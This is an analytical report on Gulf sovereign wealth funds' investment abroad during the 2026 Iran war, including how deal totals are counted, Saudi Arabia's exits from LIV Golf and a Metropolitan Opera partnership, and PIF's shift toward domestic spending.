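Gulf funds put almost half of the money they invested in the first half of 2026 into the United States, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). State-owned investors worldwide invested roughly half of their money there in 2025, or $132 billion, according to Reuters (2026). Judging by their announced deals, Gulf funds had therefore not turned away from American assets.

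Some of that American investment came before the war. Semafor lists funding rounds for xAI and Anthropic among the American deals, and the xAI round closed in January. From March to May the five biggest spenders put $14.4 billion into all developed markets, including Europe and Japan, so the United States received at most that much from them in those months, and probably less.

Martin reported in October that nearly half of the funds' investment was still going to the United States. If that share holds and the funds invest $136 billion in 2026, the country will receive about $65 billion. That is less than half of what the UAE's pledge alone would require each year if it consisted only of new investment.

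China came a distant second with 17 percent of the first-half total, or about $9 billion. The purchase of Moonton accounted for around two-thirds of that, and without it China's share would have been about 7 percent. Moonton's classification under China is also debatable. Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026) calls it a Chinese game developer, while EnterpriseAM's *SWFs are keeping busy* (2026) describes the deal as an investment in Southeast Asian gaming. A database that assigned it to Southeast Asia would show much less Gulf investment in China.

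Semafor also reported in June that the Moonton deal pushed emerging markets ahead of developed ones during the war. But The National's figures show that the five funds together invested less in emerging markets ($11.0 billion) than in developed ones ($14.4 billion). Only PIF and ADIA invested more in emerging markets, with PIF investing two and a half times as much there. ADIA's investments are better evidence of a lasting interest in emerging markets, because one purchase explains nearly all of PIF's result.

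The United Kingdom ranked third in the first half. No Gulf fund appears to have moved enough money from American deals to Chinese ones to support the view that the reviews were a political protest.

### What the totals include

Global SWF's main Gulf group consists of ADIA, ADQ, Mubadala, KIA, QIA, PIF and the Investment Corporation of Dubai, according to its annual report for 2025. Abu Dhabi changed the group in January 2026, when L'imad took over ADQ. A few days earlier, L'imad had absorbed CYVN, which owned 20 percent of the Chinese carmaker NIO, according to Global SWF (2026). A deal by one of L'imad's new subsidiaries might therefore count in 2026 even though it would not have counted under ADQ in 2025. Mubadala's $15.2 billion is reported "at group level", which suggests that it includes subsidiaries, but it is unclear whether it includes MGX, the investor closest to American AI.

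In its July newsletter, the consultancy uses different verbs for what it measures, writing that state-owned investors "deployed" money, Gulf funds "committed" it and Mubadala "invested" it. The wording matters because a fund may pay months or years after it commits.

Global SWF often seems to count investments when they are announced. It included PIF's $29 billion for Electronic Arts in its 2025 figures, but in March 2026 DW reported that the purchase would happen later that year. If so, PIF had to find most of that cash during the war, though the 2026 total includes none of it. PIF could have signed very little in 2026 and still have paid out more than in a normal year.

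A count of announced deals also reflects decisions made months earlier, because a consortium can spend most of a year negotiating the purchase of a large company. In early February, for example, Mubadala joined a group in advanced talks to buy ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, an Asian company, for more than $10 billion. If the group signed in April, the deal would suggest wartime confidence even though Mubadala had decided to pursue it before the war.

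Nobody has published how many of the 108 first-half deals began before the war. The number could easily be large, since even a deal signed in June might have started the previous autumn. But if the totals had depended on old negotiations, investment should have dropped as those ran out. Mubadala invested more in the third quarter than its average for the previous two, which is good evidence that at least one fund was making large new decisions during the war.

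Other ways of counting give very different results:

| Measure of 2025 activity | Result |
|---|---|
| Mubadala's investments, by Global SWF's count | $32.7 billion |
| Mubadala's investments, by its own count | Nearly $40 billion |
| All state-owned investors' contributions, by Global SWF's count | $278 billion in 562 deals |
| Full value of private and public deals that wealth funds backed, by S&P Global's count | $199.9 billion in 150 deals |

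Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala soars after dealmaking spree* (2026) cites Mubadala's own figure from its annual report. That figure is about a fifth higher than the outside estimate, probably because the fund knows more about its small and private investments than outsiders do. The same may be true of other funds, in which case Global SWF's totals are too low.

The last row includes money from every investor in a deal. S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026) found that the value of such deals almost tripled in a year, while their number rose by only 13 percent. A few very large takeovers can produce that pattern. The Electronic Arts takeover cost $55 billion, so a tracker that counts whole deals records almost twice what PIF agreed to contribute.

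Deal counts also miss most trades in ordinary shares and bonds. Roll notes that Gulf funds invest through private equity and venture capital vehicles, and deal counts miss much of this money too. IFSWF, which keeps a database of wealth funds' deals, excludes the reserves that central banks hold for monetary policy. If Saudi Arabia's central bank sold $20 billion of US Treasury bonds to support the budget, none of these totals would change.

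### What would bring the year to $136 billion

The October forecast implies that Gulf funds would invest about $82 billion in the second half of the year, roughly 50 percent more than in the first. One very large deal and more investment by Mubadala may be enough to produce that increase.

If the funds repeated their $53.9 billion, they would still need another $28 billion to meet the forecast. Mubadala would add almost $7 billion to what it invested in the first half if it kept up its third-quarter pace until December. The rest could come from Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. Hancock reported in June that PIF, QIA and L'imad planned to put about $24 billion into the deal, which was due to close between July and September. Together, these investments would total nearly $31 billion, slightly more than the forecast requires.

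The first-half total is too small to include all of the Paramount money. Subtracting the five funds' investments from March to May, and Mubadala's in the other three months, leaves only about $19 billion for every other Gulf deal in the half. Global SWF counted the Electronic Arts money earlier, but it may have waited with Paramount because the bid's backers were still changing. The Circuit's *Sam Altman approaches Gulf funds for OpenAI expansion* reports that L'imad replaced ADIA in a later version of the bid.

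If this explanation is right, the forecast is weak evidence of how governments felt after fighting resumed in July. The three funds had backed Paramount before the war, and by summer they could not easily have withdrawn.

Domestic deals could also raise the total, overstating how much money reached foreign companies. In August L'imad offered to buy out the other shareholders of AD Ports, an Abu Dhabi company, at a price that valued the company at $8.66 billion. AGSI mentions the offer as part of the fund's growing role in ports and railways. L'imad already owned much of AD Ports, so it had to pay only a fraction of that sum, and the money could stay entirely in the UAE.

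The Gulf funds' spending in late 2025 is a recent precedent for a strong finish to the year. *Abu Dhabi tops Mena sovereign wealth fund spending* (Cabral, 2025) reports that funds from the Middle East and North Africa invested $56.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The main Gulf funds ended that year at about $119 billion, so they must have added around $63 billion in the last three months. PIF's purchase of Electronic Arts accounts for nearly half of that. The nine-month figure evidently excludes the purchase, because including it would have put PIF ahead of the Abu Dhabi funds.

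### Whether 2026 was busier than 2025

Reports differ on how much Gulf funds invested in 2025. Salaam Gateway's *Gulf SWFs capture 43% of global deal activity in 2025* gives $119 billion, while The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026) gives $126 billion. Both put the Gulf funds' share of all state-owned investment at 43 percent. The lower figure is more likely to be right, since 43 percent of Global SWF's worldwide total of $278 billion is about $119 billion.

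The forecast for 2026 is not comparable with the $119 billion reported for 2025. It is 14 percent higher, which would make 2026 the busiest year on record, since The Star calls the 2025 total a record. But Martin reports that Global SWF expected 2026 to be the second-busiest. Either the consultancy has since revised the 2025 total to more than $136 billion, or the forecast covers a wider group of funds.

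The $82 billion estimate for the second half has the same problem. If the forecast covers more funds than the half-year count did, the $53.9 billion leaves out what the additional funds invested from January to June, and the funds would need to invest less than $82 billion in the second half to reach the forecast.

The comparison of the five biggest spenders is more reliable because it uses nearly the same funds in both years, and it shows a pace close to that of 2025. The whole group also kept a similar pace, investing about $9.0 billion a month in the first half of 2026, compared with $9.9 billion a month in 2025, or $7.5 billion without the investment in the video-game company Electronic Arts. The war clearly did not cause investment to collapse, but whether investment grew depends largely on whether Electronic Arts is counted.

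### How a fund can buy more and still save cash

Global SWF's totals count purchases without subtracting sales. If a fund buys $10 billion of assets and sells $12 billion, it adds $10 billion to the total while bringing home a net $2 billion. So a government could use its wealth fund to cover a deficit even in a record year for deals.

Gulf funds were selling investments as well as buying them. In the week that Savvy Games agreed to buy Moonton, Mubadala made 17 times its money by selling an investment in cooling technology for AI, EnterpriseAM reported. Funds routinely sell successful investments to pay for new ones, so this sale is not a sign of distress. But the half-year total includes the Moonton purchase and not the Mubadala sale, so it would be the same even if Mubadala had sent the proceeds to the treasury.

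Deal counts can also fail to show the start of a slowdown, because a wealth fund rarely announces that it has declined to invest in a manager's next fund. It may still go ahead with a large purchase that its leaders have worked on for a year, so the total stays high while smaller managers stop getting replies from Gulf investors. Rob Day's remark that Gulf investors had paused work on new deals could be accurate for his part of the market even though the biggest funds were setting a record.

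Aka's forecast was about new commitments of this kind, and Global SWF's figures cannot show whether he was right. The figures are, however, strong evidence against the fear that Gulf money would disappear from large American deals. Gulf funds other than Qatar's kept investing in those deals at close to their pre-war pace for at least seven months. The funds probably also paid out more cash on these deals than the 2026 totals suggest.

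## What was cut or redirected, and whether the war was the cause

Gulf funds kept investing abroad during the war, but Saudi Arabia ended some of its best-known foreign commitments. In April 2026 it decided to stop funding LIV Golf, a professional golf league, and dropped a deal worth up to $200 million with the Metropolitan Opera in New York. The war was probably the reason it dropped the opera deal, and probably hastened its decision to stop funding LIV Golf. But PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, had announced in 2024 that it would shift toward domestic investment, and the foreign share of its portfolio had already fallen to its new target before the fighting began.

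### The confirmed withdrawals

| What Saudi Arabia dropped | Date | Sum | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding of LIV Golf after the 2026 season | 30 April 2026 | More than $5 billion already spent | PIF's "investment priorities and current macro dynamics" |
| Partnership with the Metropolitan Opera | 21–23 April 2026 | Up to $200 million over eight years | The kingdom's economic situation |
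| Saudi Arabia Snooker Masters, two years into a ten-year deal | April 2026 | $3 million prize fund | Mutual agreement |
| Women's tennis season finale, after a three-year contract | Spring 2026 | $15 million tournament | None on record |
| Bid for the 2035 Rugby World Cup | Spring 2026 | None published | None on record |
| 2029 Asian Winter Games | January 2026 | None published | The mountain resort could not host them |

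PIF had already spent the $5 billion on LIV Golf and cannot recover it by leaving, whereas the opera house never received the $200 million. LIV played five seasons, so it cost PIF about $1 billion a year on average. The opera deal would have cost $25 million a year. Even with the tennis and snooker money, these decisions probably save Saudi Arabia little more than $1 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the budget deficit it expects for 2026, so they could not have done much to pay for the war.

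### LIV Golf

PIF announced its exit from LIV Golf two months after the first strikes on Iran. Good Morning America's *LIV Golf to lose investment from Saudi Arabia, fund says* quotes the fund's explanation that the league's long-term cost no longer suited "the current phase of PIF's investment strategy". The phrase "macro dynamics" in the same statement could refer to the war, oil prices or interest rates.

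PIF had reasons besides the war to leave LIV. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported that the fund was already weighing an exit before the war. LIV had no major broadcasting contract, which also limited what it could charge sponsors. Sportcal therefore describes PIF as the league's only real source of finance. *LIV Golf files for bankruptcy protection* (Bomey, 2026) links the decision to the war but also notes that the league never found a viable business model.

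Later events suggest that the business model mattered more. LIV filed for bankruptcy protection on 8 September and hoped to survive on a $300 million investment from BC Partners Credit. CBS News' *LIV Golf shutting down after debtors bail and players head for exits* reports that Jon Rahm and several other leading players were not interested in the slimmed-down league, and that LIV's lawyer told a court on 5 November that it would shut down. If PIF had given up a healthy business only because it needed cash, another investor would probably have bought it. This evidence is imperfect, because PIF's departure itself gave the players a reason to leave.

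*Sergio Garcia Masters tantrum and LIV Golf funding cut* (Price, 2026) reports a more personal explanation from the Financial Times, which linked the decision by PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, to a LIV player's outburst at the Masters tournament. The outburst might have affected the timing, but $5 billion of spending is reason enough for a fund to reconsider.

### The Metropolitan Opera

The Met was to provide services in return for the Saudi money, though the opera deal is often called a gift. Under the plan announced in September 2025, the company would train Saudi artists and perform in a new opera house near Riyadh for three weeks each winter, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia lures The Met Opera with $200M deal* (2025). The Saudi partner was the culture ministry, not PIF.

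Saudi officials told the Metropolitan Opera's leaders in a video call on 21 April that they were now paying only for "essential" projects, according to The Standard's *Saudi Arabia withdraws potential US200 million funding from NY Met Opera*. Peter Gelb, the Met's general manager, said the Saudis had withdrawn because of the war, which is the most direct explanation given for any of the cuts. Two days after the call, the Met publicly blamed "the current economic situation in Saudi Arabia", according to The New Arab's *Met Opera says Saudi partnership has fallen through* (2026).

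There are still reasons to doubt that the war was the cause. USA Art News' *Saudis Renege on Met Opera Deal, Berlin Senator Resigns, and More* reports that the Met had already begun cutting costs because the promised money had not arrived, so the ministry may have been hesitating for some time. The building may also have been late. Semafor expected it to open in 2028, while CBS News' *Metropolitan Opera's funding agreement with Saudi Arabia falls through, Met officials say* gives a completion date of 2029.

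The sum was also tiny for the kingdom, which, at the rate of its expected 2026 deficit, borrows or draws down $25 million in less than four hours. The ministry probably did not need the $25 million a year. More likely, the war led officials to apply a stricter rule to everything, and foreign opera was easy to classify as inessential. The agreement was also only a nonbinding memorandum.

### Smaller cuts, and reports that PIF disputed

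According to Middle East Eye, the snooker tour said it and the Saudi federation had "mutually agreed" to end the Masters and the World Pool Championship. Neither side publicly blamed the war, although the timing suggests it may have played a part. DW describes Saudi Arabia as withdrawing its funding for the women's tennis final, but Newsday reports that the three-year contract was already in its last year.

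Saudi Arabia announced in January, before the war, that the unfinished Trojena resort would not be able to host the Winter Games, so the war cannot have been the cause. Trojena is part of Neom, the giant development in the kingdom's northwest. In March, Italian and Malaysian builders confirmed that PIF had canceled billions of dollars of contracts there, according to the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe also found that work on The Line, Neom's 170-kilometer linear city, had almost stopped.

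Al-Rumayyan gave a different account in April, insisting that PIF had canceled no projects at Neom and was only realigning its investments, The National reported. He and the builders may both be right if PIF still intends to finish Trojena someday with other contractors, though the distinction matters little to a company that has lost its contract. Al-Rumayyan also said that finishing The Line by 2030 would be good but was "not a must".

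In April PIF sold its 70 percent stake in Al-Hilal, a Riyadh club, to the Saudi company Kingdom Holding, so the sale was not a withdrawal from an overseas investment. The same month Al-Rumayyan and about two dozen colleagues went to Britain to review PIF's controlling stake in Newcastle United. Steptoe reported the review but no decision to sell.

Saudi Arabia still gives sport some support. In October El Plural's *La era del cheque en blanco saudí empieza a agotarse* (2026) described new controls on football spending and a slowdown at Neom's stadium, but concluded that Riyadh was still backing sport and now expected a return. PIF also said in its LIV announcement that it "remains committed to deploying capital internationally", the Morning Star reported.

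### PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030

PIF's board approved a five-year strategy in April. According to PIF (2026), it divides the fund's investments into three portfolios:

- The **Vision Portfolio** develops six parts of the Saudi economy: tourism and entertainment, urban development, advanced manufacturing, industry and logistics, clean energy and water, and Neom.
- The **Strategic Portfolio** manages large existing assets for higher returns and invests in long-term global trends.
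- The **Financial Portfolio** invests in global markets, directly and through outside managers.

American AI companies would most naturally fit the second or third portfolio. PIF lists AI among the global themes it wants to invest in, but it did not set an amount for any portfolio in its announcement.

The announcement also left out the figure that drew the most attention abroad. According to The National, PIF will put about 80 percent of its $925 billion into Saudi Arabia and cut the foreign share to 20 percent, from a peak of 30 percent. The cut came six weeks into the war and looked like a response to it.

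But Al-Rumayyan had announced almost the same target at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024. Zawya reported then that PIF would lower the foreign share from 30 percent to between 18 and 20 percent. The war therefore did not produce the target and does not seem to have made it stricter.

PIF had also already met the target for its international share. Its 2025 annual report, published in August (PIF, 2026), puts international investments at 663 billion riyals ($177 billion), or 20 percent of the total, up from about 17 percent a year earlier. Anyone who expected PIF to sell a third of its foreign holdings was relying on the 30 percent peak, which dates from 2020, according to Sportcal.

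The $177 billion is less than the roughly $220 billion that PIF holds outside its local investments, because the $220 billion also includes the fund's treasury. About 40 percent of PIF's international investments are in the United States, so its US holdings would be worth around $71 billion today. PIF's American publicists put its US investment at "over $170 billion to date". That total is nearly as large as the whole foreign portfolio, so it must include money PIF has since taken out or some broader kind of spending.

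### Whether the amount abroad can still rise

In 2024 Al-Rumayyan said that the dollar amount invested abroad would stay the same even if the foreign share fell, because the whole fund would grow. Whether that amount can stay the same or rise depends on the starting share. The table applies different shares to a $925 billion portfolio.

| Starting foreign share | Amount abroad | Portfolio at which 20% equals that amount | Growth needed |
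|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, the 2020 peak | $278 billion | $1.39 trillion | 50% |
| 24%, everything outside local investments | $222 billion | $1.11 trillion | 20% |
| 20%, the share at the end of 2025 | $185 billion | $925 billion | None |
| 17%, the share at the end of 2024 | $157 billion | $786 billion | None |

If PIF started from the 30 percent peak, it would have to grow by more than 8 percent a year until 2030 to keep the same amount abroad, but with its actual share as the starting point, any growth would increase that amount.

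Growth is not certain, however. PIF's assets shrank slightly in 2025, the first drop this decade, according to Semafor's *PIF's assets shrink by $10 billion* (2026). Middle East Online's *Saudi PIF assets reach $910 billion in 2025, below Vision 2030 target* (2026) puts the year's target at $1.09 trillion. DealStreetAsia's *Saudi PIF annualised total shareholder returns fall to 5.8%* reports that the fund's average annual return since 2017 fell from 7.2 percent at the end of 2024 to 5.8 percent at the end of 2025. If both figures are ordinary compound averages, PIF lost about 4 percent in 2025.

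Even steady growth might bring foreign companies very little new money. If every part of PIF earned 5.8 percent a year and reinvested it, the fund would be worth about $1.2 trillion by 2030, and a 20 percent foreign share would be $240 billion. But the existing foreign holdings would grow to around $235 billion by themselves, leaving room for only about $5 billion of new money over five years. Even if Al-Rumayyan's claim is correct, American companies could raise almost nothing more from PIF.

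The purchase of Electronic Arts makes it harder for PIF to keep foreign assets at 20 percent of its portfolio. If PIF paid its full $29 billion share and nothing else changed, that figure would rise to 22 or 23 percent. To get back to 20 percent, PIF would have to sell other foreign assets or wait for its Saudi ones to grow. PIF can exceed its own target, but the purchase could still leave less room for AI investments.

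### The pull of spending at home

| State | Main needs at home | Amounts on record |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Defense, export routes and local AI | $70 billion military budget for 2027, up $2.4 billion; $2.6 billion from Aramco for its stake in Humain |
| UAE | Ports and railways outside Hormuz | Buyout offer that valued AD Ports at $8.66 billion |
| Qatar | Repairs and economic support | Three to five years of work on 17 percent of LNG capacity |
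| Kuwait | The budget deficit | About $28 billion this fiscal year |

Only part of this money would otherwise have gone abroad. The Saudi finance ministry pays for defense, for instance, although PIF owns a weapons manufacturer, SAMI, that may need more capital. AGSI considers PIF well suited to fund defense-related projects and economic infrastructure because so much of its portfolio is already in the kingdom.

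Saudi Arabia also has 37.8 million people, far more than any other Gulf state, and Steptoe argues that this obliges it to put more of its capital into companies that hire citizens. PIF invested more than $199 billion at home between 2021 and 2025, or about $40 billion a year, so the pressure to invest domestically was strong well before Iran closed the strait.

The war probably changed what PIF wants to build. Steptoe expects the fund to pay for repairs to petrochemical plants and for new export routes to the Red Sea. Al-Rumayyan called Oxagon, Neom's industrial port on that coast, a "must have". The port is a useful place to load cargo when Hormuz is closed, though it had been part of the plan since 2021.

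Emirati funds differ more from one another. L'imad, which already had a large domestic portfolio, plans to invest billions in port facilities that let cargo bypass the strait. ADIA, which invests abroad, would need a different mandate to do the same. Emirates Global Aluminium, which Mubadala and Dubai's state investment company jointly own, arranged in September to ship more metal from the UAE's eastern coast. That protects an existing business and need not take much money from foreign deals.

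Airlines had an obvious case for public money after losing so many passengers, but it is unclear how much their owners gave them. Riyadh Air, PIF's new airline, ordered up to 50 long-haul Airbus jets in 2025, and PIF will need cash for it with or without a war.

Local AI spending competes most directly with investment in American developers. According to Madhyamam, PIF wants 1,800 megawatts of data centers by 2030, over a third of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Humain's plans include 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would cost $720 million at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier for Emirati purchases. Most of that would go to American suppliers. Saudi money moved from xAI to Humain may therefore still reach Nvidia, but it would no longer fund an American developer.

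### What a change caused by the war would look like

A cut planned before the war should not be attributed to it, and most of the Saudi cuts were planned earlier. In September 2025 the crown prince told the Shura Council, an advisory assembly, that he would "cancel or radically change" targets in Vision 2030. Toward the end of that year "everything in the PIF world" was under serious review, according to a BBC Sport source cited by News Times (2026). That review reportedly followed a budget deficit of $73 billion, larger than the one the government expects for 2026.

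The large projects were also disappointing before the war. PIF valued its biggest developments, which it calls giga-projects, at 211 billion riyals ($56 billion) at the end of 2024, down from 241 billion a year earlier. In December 2025 the finance minister said the kingdom was willing to scale some of them back. Al-Rumayyan did not choose between the two explanations, telling Al Arabiya that PIF kept reassessing its priorities "whether due to the war or reasons related to economic feasibility", as DW reported.

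A government short of cash because of a war would probably also drop good investments along with bad ones, or sell whatever it could fastest. Saudi Arabia was more selective. It left a golf league that lost money and an opera partnership that would have earned it little, but continued with the purchase of Electronic Arts and supported Paramount's takeover plans. Those deals are far more expensive than anything it dropped. They may also please Trump, whose son-in-law Jared Kushner arranged the Electronic Arts deal, so politics, as well as expected profit, could explain the choice.

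The war's effect is clearest where money was not the issue. Newsday reports that organizers canceled the 2026 Saudi Formula 1 race because of the fighting itself. The link is less clear for the opera deal, though Saudi officials gave the war as their reason and no one has reported an earlier plan to cancel. PIF was already considering an exit from LIV Golf, and the war probably let it justify leaving at once.

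Lost oil income does not easily explain the differences among the four states. If it had driven the cuts, Kuwait and Qatar should have withdrawn from the most commitments, but the best-documented withdrawals are Saudi, even though the kingdom's total revenue rose slightly in the first nine months of the year. Publicity may explain part of the contrast, because a golf league losing its sponsor gets worldwide news coverage that less prominent cuts do not.

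Qatar fits the pattern, although QIA canceled no project as famous as LIV Golf. Even the smaller estimate of its wartime slowdown, $700 million a quarter, would come to $2.8 billion over a year, more than Saudi Arabia saved by leaving golf, opera, tennis and snooker combined.
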